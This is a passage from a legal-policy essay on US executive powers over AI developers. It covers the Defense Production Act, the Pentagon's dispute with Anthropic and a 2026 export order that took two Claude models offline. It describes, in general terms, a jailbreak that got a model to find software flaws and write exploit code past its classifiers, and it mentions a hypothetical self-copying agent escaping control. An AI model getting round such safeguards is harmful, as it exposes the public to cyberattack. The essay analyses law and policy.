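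The company's best hope in the ruling is Roberts's description, in the part that six justices joined, of IEEPA's verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". Training a model domestically is not obviously foreign commerce. But Roberts was describing how presidents had used the law, and a company with customers in fifty countries is engaged in foreign commerce in the ordinary sense.

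The major-questions doctrine could also be a stronger constraint here than it was in the tariff case. The three dissenters objected to using it in foreign affairs, but they have supported it in domestic cases. If they saw a halt to an American company's research as a domestic matter, they could join Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett in requiring clear authorisation from Congress, for six votes in total. If they saw it as a defence against foreign spies, there might be only three. Mark and Scher expect the doctrine to require new legislation from Congress before agencies can license AI models, though they accept that existing emergency law may be enough in a true emergency. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees little room for federal regulation of open-weight models after the Court's recent rulings.

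A court that followed the statute's text would probably strike down a freeze on a purely domestic training run but uphold many restrictions on the laboratory's foreign business. Until the court ruled, the company would have to obey the order because its managers could go to prison for defying it. The company could ask for an injunction, and TikTok won its first one within about ten days of suing in Washington. A judge might take longer if the government relied on a secret assessment that a model could shut down the power grid. The toy makers waited ten months for their judgment. Importers can get their money back after such a delay, but a laboratory could not recover the training time it lost while its competitors continued.

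## The Defense Production Act, the steel seizure and control of private computing capacity

IEEPA lets a president freeze a company's property but not run the company. In 1952 President Harry Truman took over most of the American steel industry to keep it running, although no statute allowed him to do it that way. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, and lawyers would almost certainly start with that case if officials took over a data centre.

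### Fifty-five days in 1952

While the United States was fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union wanted a raise that the companies would not pay without a large price increase. The union postponed its strike for more than three months while a government board looked for a settlement, then set it for 9 April. On the evening of 8 April, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the mills, arguing that a stoppage would endanger the soldiers. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep managing the mills, now on behalf of the United States.

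Truman had other legal options. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 would have let him ask a court to delay the strike for 80 days, but the union had already waited longer than that. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War, then included an emergency power to requisition property, with conditions on procedure and payment. Truman did not use this power because, the government's lawyers said, it was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming for the crisis which was at hand".

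The companies sued at once. On 29 April Judge David Pine ruled against the seizure, after a government lawyer had told him that the only limits on executive power were the ballot box and impeachment. An appeals court suspended Pine's order the next day. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May, began hearing it on 12 May and ruled 6–3 against the government on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. Truman returned the mills the same day. The workers then went on strike for 53 days, which even admirers of the ruling should count as a drawback.

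Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that Truman had reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and offered to accept whatever it decided. Congress did nothing. In Vinson's view, the president had only kept the mills open until Congress could act. A president would probably defend an emergency order against an AI company the same way.

The courts could move quickly in the steel seizure case because the order was public and hardly anyone disputed the facts. That would not be true if a president seized a data centre because of a classified test result.

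### What Jackson's categories would mean for a data centre

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the majority but wrote a separate opinion that sorted presidential actions by their relation to Congress. Later courts have relied on his opinion more than on the majority opinion.

A president has the most power when Congress has authorised the action. Suppose a statute let the president take control of a data centre when a model inside it had escaped its developer's control. A court would check whether the model had escaped and whether the owner would be compensated, but it would probably defer on the rest. No such statute exists. The requisition power in the Defense Production Act expired in 1953. A 1948 law still lets the president take over a plant that refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces, but it covers "articles or materials", and a cloud company could argue that computing time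 is neither.

When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, Jackson wrote, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends more on events than on legal theory. A seizure might fall in this zone if a company refused to switch off an AI agent that was copying itself to other machines. The argument that the president must act quickly is strongest in such a case, and I expect judges would tolerate a seizure of a few hours more readily than one that lasted months.

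A president has the least power when acting against the will of Congress, and Jackson put the steel seizure in this category. Congress had laid down other procedures, and in 1947 it had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes. By the same reasoning, if Congress passed the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, a president who met its conditions would have strong legal authority, but one who ignored them would be in a weaker legal position than a president is today, without such a law. Even if Congress only debated and rejected a seizure power, that might weaken a later president's claim to it.

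### What the Defense Production Act can do with compute

The DPA's priority orders require a company to accept a government contract and perform it before its other work, if the president considers the contract necessary for national defence. In 2020 Trump used this power to get ventilators from General Motors. A similar order could make a cloud company run a Pentagon job before a private customer's. A cluster busy with government work could not be used to train other models, even though the order would not prohibit training them.

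Allocation goes further than priority orders. The act lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities", and its definition of facilities covers most commercial buildings, which would include data centres. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation order can require a company to stop making a product or using particular facilities. But officials are supposed to use allocation only when priority orders cannot meet a defence need. To control the general market in a material, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to national defence. High-end chips might meet that test during a shortage. But a president who used allocation to stop a dangerous training run would be addressing a danger rather than a shortage, and would be using a law meant to increase production to restrict it.

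The act's industry survey power only lets the government gather information. The president can require reports and inspect records, premises and property, according to the text quoted in *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center. Officials could use this power to find a large computing cluster, but not to switch it off. The act also lets the government pay for new production through loans and subsidies, which could help build computing capacity.

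All of these powers depend on what counts as "national defence". In 1950 the term covered military and atomic energy operations. Mehra describes how Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Presidents have also stretched the term. Trump used the act to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic, and Biden used it in 2022 to speed up deliveries of ingredients for baby formula. Grabow (2026) concludes in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that administrations of both parties have made the act a general-purpose tool of economic intervention.

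Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and one expiry date was 30 September 2025. The government has since used powers that were due to expire then. In October 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries. In November, according to the news site Newsroom America, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities. Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) reported Trump's finding in June that weapons supply was under threat, but this is weaker evidence because the finding concerned voluntary agreements between companies, which fall under a permanent part of the act. The priority and allocation powers have had the same expiry date as the funding and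 survey powers, so they are very probably in force too.

Congress has let the act expire at least once, in September 1990, a few weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait, so it was not in force during the Gulf War. Mehra writes that President George H. W. Bush issued an executive order that imitated some of the act's provisions until the war ended.

### President Biden's reporting rule

President Biden was the first to use the act to regulate AI. His executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to report to the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The reports had to cover the training, who held the model weights, how the company protected them, and the results of safety tests.

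Companies also had to report the location and size of any cluster in a single data centre that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second and whose machines were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold, though real training runs would take longer because they use only part of that speed. The two thresholds complemented each other well, since officials would know about the machines that could train such a model even if nobody reported the training.

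The order relied on the survey power. Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* reported in January 2024 that the technology lobby, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were trying to weaken the order just before its first major deadlines. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican working with the Democratic majority leader on AI legislation, said "There's not a national emergency" on AI. Two writers from the campaign group Americans for Prosperity made the same objection in The Hill's *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent*, warning that treating AI as an emergency would create an endless crisis that would transfer power over the economy from Congress to the president.

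The administration answered that AI's threat to national security justified using the act. It also had a simpler legal answer, because the survey power does not require an emergency. The president may collect information to study whether American industry can support national defence, and the Commerce Department does this routinely. Rounds's point is still a reasonable objection to the policy, because the public thinks of the DPA as a law for wars and disasters.

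Mehra makes a better legal objection. The act ties information-gathering to its own purposes, which she reads as ensuring that the country has enough of the goods it needs for defence. AI was not in short supply, and the order cited fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. But those worries come from the order's opening statements of policy, while the section that required the reports covered models that could pose serious security risks, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. That section also mentioned national defence and critical infrastructure, both of which appear in the act. I think a court would probably have upheld a one-off survey on this basis, but an open-ended reporting requirement would have been harder to defend as a study of industry.

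The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. As a result, no court had to decide whether the reporting requirement was lawful.

Mehra suggested that Trump keep the power but use it in a narrower order aimed at foreign threats. Such an order could make developers disclose security weaknesses and even train their models to counter attacks by foreign adversaries. Telling a company how to train a model would intrude on it far more than requiring it to report. Mehra objected to Biden's purpose, and her proposal would have let a president whose purpose she approved of demand more of companies than Biden had.

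### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Thirteen months after the revocation, a member of Trump's cabinet threatened to use the DPA against an AI company. Most of the facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out what the two sides did not dispute.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on Claude's use and accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance, and that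 Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon and other agencies. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, designate Anthropic as essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

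Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months.

Hegseth did not carry out the DPA threat, so nobody knows whether a court would have allowed it. The Pentagon could have argued that it wanted a product Anthropic already supplied, with only the contract terms changed. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions once the Pentagon had the model. But under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may refuse a priority order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the supplier doesn't sell. Anthropic's military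 contracts had always contained the two restrictions, which supports refusal on the first ground. The second would have mattered if the Pentagon had demanded a retrained version of Claude, which the company had never sold.

In the Pentagon's account of the dispute, a private company tried to control military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a war. He also accused the company of demanding an "approval role" in operations, questioning how the military had used Claude, and becoming more hostile in the press. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the case more moderately. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks the military cannot depend on a supplier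 that reserves control over lawful uses.

Anthropic says the government punished it for disagreeing in public. The company said it had never objected to a particular military operation and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also gave the court evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model after delivery. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a meeting in which Anthropic had said the Pentagon could call to ask for an exception to its restrictions. That was presented as a concession, but a commander might reasonably dislike having to call during an operation.

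### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon used two statutes for the designation, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction in San Francisco against the government's measures. She wrote that if the concern is "the integrity of the operational chain of command," the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called her decision "a disgrace". The government appealed a week later, Newsday (2026) reported.

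On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in her final judgment. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company's speech, and had imposed the penalties without first giving it a hearing. The 2010 law behind this designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a sensitive system. It does not authorise a ban on unrelated business between Anthropic and defence contractors. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, notes that the Pentagon can still choose another supplier by lawful means.

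Lin thought the two threats of 24 February contradicted each other, because the DPA would have treated Anthropic as essential and the designation treated it as dangerous. I find this less decisive than she did, because a buyer can depend on a supplier it does not trust, and has good reason to worry when it does. Her stronger evidence is that on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

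The other case concerned a 2018 law on supply chain security, which lets an agency skip some of the usual steps when national security is urgent. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend this designation. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes the judges as saying the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what makes a national-security interest urgent. But they weighed the country's active military conflict against what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had estimated that the harm could reach billions of dollars.

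On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national-security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This reasoning avoids Lin's objection that Anthropic cannot change a model the Pentagon already has, because Anthropic could build its preferences into the next one. Lin's answer was that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before using it, and nothing in the government's evidence explained why those tests would miss the problem. At the hearing in May, however, Judge Neomi Rao had called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and tests of such a system can never rule out every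 surprise.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". I think she has the better argument, because Anthropic had put its restrictions in the contract, whereas a saboteur would hide what a product will refuse to do. The majority's fear would also apply to any supplier that had ever disagreed with the Pentagon.

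Jackson's categories help explain why the courts disagreed. The majority in Washington thought Congress had authorised what Hegseth did, so it deferred to him. Lin thought he had gone beyond what Congress allowed, and so gave his national security claim much less weight. The outcome therefore depended almost entirely on the definition of "supply chain risk", much as the Michigan coal plant case depended on the definition of an emergency.

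Both rulings stand for now, so the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work, but Lin's judgment still blocks the wider penalties. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. It argued that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because the full court has reversed its own panels in three major cases since 2018 after they sided with the executive.

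### From one administration to the next

Biden used the DPA to ask AI companies what they were doing, and the next administration threatened to use it to make one of them hand over its product on the government's terms. There is little evidence that Biden's order led to Defence Secretary Hegseth's threat. The survey power gave Hegseth no authority to compel anyone to supply anything, and a defence secretary would know about the act without Biden's example. Biden's order may have made it seem more normal to apply the act to AI, but nobody can measure that effect.

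Trump was able to revoke the reporting rule with a signature because it existed only in an executive order. Officials lost the information it would have given them about large training runs, but the act remained, with powers much stronger than the one Biden had used. A president cannot limit a power for later administrations by using it gently, because his restraint does not change the statute they inherit.

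The supply chain laws changed purpose in a similar way. In 2010 Congress was worried about attacks on military networks through a globalised technology industry, and the Pentagon's instructions referred to foreign intelligence services and terrorists. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic, an American company, a supply chain risk after a contract dispute. Raul (2026), in *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, calls the ban a power grab and wants Congress to decide how the government may use frontier AI. He served in the Reagan White House and signed a brief supporting Anthropic.

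Congress has considered a narrower remedy. In July, *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported that the following year's defence bill would bar the government from designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. That change alone would leave the DPA as it is, and a future defence secretary could still threaten to invoke it, as Hegseth did.

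## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued an order under export law barring foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and within hours Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Hegseth, by contrast, never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

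### From the release to the withdrawal

Anthropic had released the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which the company says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked its requests and answers, and diverted requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

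Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the release. It also set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, so a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous. Anthropic warned at the launch that it probably could not rule out all jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards.

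By Friday, researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it seems unlikely that the researchers' report was meant to damage the company.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that day. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a repost of Bloomberg's report. This covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company would face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal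 Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Perez cites an Axios headline saying that Anthropic was given 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

The order's terms allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for all customers that night and left its older models running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) apologised to customers and called the order a misunderstanding.

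### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, gave the government's side in public. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product before safety, and described the export control as a reluctant last resort. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*, reported a similar complaint from a senior official two days after the letter.

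Lutnick's letter instead stressed officials' fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The two explanations are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service could use a jailbreak too. But the letter did not describe the jailbreak, and Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

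Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix any flaws, which is routine work for people who defend computer systems. The company later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one.

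Both sides' public accounts are incomplete. In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and it acknowledged the exploit code eighteen days later. It did not respond in either statement to Sacks's claim that it had refused to act before the order. Anthropic also ran the tests on other models itself, although it named the models, so outsiders could try to repeat the tests. The government has published no technical assessment.

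The government's best argument is that Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, and an official who sees someone bypass those safeguards once cannot immediately know what else the method would unlock. This holds however serious those particular flaws were. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. It also reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary of CAISI's view, Sacks's talk of a cyber weapon looks exaggerated, but it would not show that officials were wrong to worry on 12 June, before anybody had checked.

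### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic and the government talked every day for the next two weeks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Dozens of cybersecurity experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban, as eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026) reported on 16 June. The jailbroken model had looked for flaws before attackers could find them, which is what many such experts do for a living.

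On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of "trusted partners", those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, says the partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, perhaps because the government knew who would be using it.

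In the same letter, Lutnick noted Anthropic's promise to cooperate with the government on standards and on releases of the two models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that he also reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

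Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the Amazon technique. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and sends those requests to Opus 4.8 instead. It also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, which is a real drawback given that Anthropic maintains the blocked behaviour was not dangerous. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on 1 July.

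Besides a better classifier, Anthropic had by then promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, set up teams for shared government priorities, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this continued nearly two years of work with the government. But according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, the department dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to a set of security commitments. People outside the talks can't tell which of the promises Anthropic would have made anyway.

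### The legal basis of the letter

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company. Such letters about chips usually name particular buyers in China and often precede public restrictions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

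The letter cited two provisions. The first is section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, the department's rules on technology with civilian and military uses. It lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, is part of the Export Control Reform Act and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

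Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Such a requirement covers a Canadian lawyer using Fable 5 to draft contracts as well as a Chinese intelligence officer. The government could answer that an intelligence officer can open an account from Canada under a false name, and that a company unable to check nationality on 12 June could hardly have caught him.

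The provision on emerging technologies has no such list of countries, but it may require a slower procedure. In a bipartisan letter of 18 June, four House members asked whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). If they read the statute correctly, Lutnick could use its worldwide reach only after completing that process. The rule on military intelligence allowed him to act at once, but it covers only particular countries. It is doubtful that he could combine the speed of the rule with the reach of the statute.

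### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter covered both ordinary exports, in which something is sent abroad, and "deemed exports", which happen when somebody in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. American law treats a deemed export as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if an engineer in California gives controlled source code to a colleague from India who has no green card, that counts as an export to India.

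The difficulty is that somebody who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only an answer, while the weights and source code stay with Anthropic. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, as long as the provider transferred no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they are still on the department's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to such access, which it would have had little reason to do if the department already had that power.

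The Harvard Law Review also cites the department's 2016 rules, under which "theoretical or potential access" to technology doesn't count as releasing it. The Review calls it a considerable stretch to treat an exchange with a chatbot as a release of the model.

The department would probably respond by citing distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's knowledge, then access begins to look like a transfer of technology. But the Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse engineering. A programmer can, with effort, work back from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations expressly exclude finished programs ("object code") from the definition of a deemed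 export.

That comparison is good but not conclusive. A competitor that reverse engineers a program gets only that program, while a laboratory that distils a frontier model may save months of research across many fields. This difference would be a reasonable ground for Congress to change the law, but a weaker one for the department to reinterpret rules it wrote for a different technology.

Anthropic might also have used an exception for widely disseminated software, which the Harvard Law Review calls a plausible option. This argument would have been awkward to combine with the previous one, because the company would have had to say that giving the public access to Fable 5 disseminated it, but that giving a foreigner access released nothing.

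Rozenshtein considers the model weights the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But an order limited to the weights would not have affected ordinary users. It would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the safeguards. Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible legal framework, unlike the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a supply chain risk, but he does not think that framework clearly covered remote access.

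### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated, but one of its customers sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to annul the order. The customer, Legion LegalTech, is a San Jose start-up that builds AI tools for lawyers. Its complaint says that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion has employees in Canada, so the ban on foreigners affected it directly. The company claimed that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive, TechSpot reports. The public had been able to use the model for only three days, so a judge might have questioned how Legion had come to depend on it so quickly.

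The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and the case has produced no known ruling. Courts usually dismiss a case when the order no longer exists. They can make an exception if the order ended too quickly for review and the same party is likely to face a similar one, but Legion would have to persuade a judge that another ban was reasonably likely. The legal question remains open, and the department can rely on the same reading if it issues another order.

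Two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, asked Lutnick twelve questions in the House letter. They asked what evidence there was of the military intelligence risk, whether other public models had the same abilities, whether the department had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and who would decide when access could return. They requested an answer by 26 June, but no written reply is public.

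Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, answered some questions about the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July. He said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reports. He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

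In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 3 August, five Democrats asked what the criteria, legal authority and right of appeal were, which suggests they still did not know seven weeks after the order. They also asked, as the House members had not, how the government records changes to a model that it requests informally while the company faces an export control. The new classifier may have been such a change. When a regulator orders a company to alter a product, it normally leaves a document that others can read and challenge.

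### An emergency order without an emergency

The June 2026 order worked like an emergency power in practice, but nobody declared an emergency. Lutnick did not need a declaration because the Export Control Reform Act is a permanent law for ordinary licensing. The National Emergencies Act therefore did not apply, and neither did its requirements for a published declaration and yearly renewal or its fast procedure for a vote in Congress.

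The procedures of the National Emergencies Act are weak and might well have changed nothing, but an emergency declaration would at least have put the government's reasons in the Federal Register. If the president had used IEEPA, his lawyers would also have had to identify a foreign threat and explain why the Berman Amendment, which protects exports of information, did not cover a model's answers. Officials who can choose between IEEPA and a law with fewer conditions have good reason to prefer the latter.

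But the lack of a declaration also had an advantage. Lutnick's letter affected only two models from one company and gave the president no additional powers. A declared AI emergency would have made other statutory powers available to him, and his successors might have renewed it for decades, as presidents have done with the emergency over Iran.

The six questions have these answers:

1. Who gave the order? Lutnick signed it. Kessler told the House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not require one. When a company applies for an ordinary export licence, by contrast, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application too.
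2. On what trigger? The legal test was an "unacceptable risk" of diversion, and the event behind it was a report of a jailbreak that had caused no known harm. The department has not said how serious a jailbreak must be.
3. With what powers? The letter only required a licence. But the department could refuse one for as long as it liked, which gave it leverage over matters the letter did not mention, such as access to Anthropic's future models.
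4. For how long? "Until further notice", in the words of the letter.
5. Who could end it? The department could, at any time. A court might have, if a case had lasted long enough. Congress would have needed a new law, which the president could veto, and had no fast procedure for passing one.
6. What could courts and the public see? The government published neither the letter nor its evidence. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions under it from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger has to show that the department went beyond its legal authority or violated the Constitution. It is not enough to show that the decision was unreasonable.

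Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained at the July hearing that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. The Hungarian government used decrees to avoid parliamentary debate, but it had to publish them, whereas Lutnick's letter became public only because journalists obtained it.

### From one letter to a system of approval

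On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It told officials to create a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before its release. An earlier draft said 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models the framework covered, using tests that may be classified. "Trusted partners" would also get early access, presumably so they could fix their systems before attackers had the same tools.

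*Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, disclaims any intention to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An analysis in Just Security explains that the administration would have needed an existing or new statute to require permits, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt without one.

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6. The company had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The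 public got the model about two weeks late.

The request to OpenAI apparently had no legal force. Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements that the laboratories had been signing since 2024, and says that OpenAI complied under protest. The request was not an order, so a court could not have annulled it. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen an order take two of Anthropic's models offline.

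The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the executive order classifies the tests and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework itself. A White House official replied that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft in late July and suggested changes, Fortune (2026) reported. Smaller laboratories had not seen it, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes their unhappiness. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

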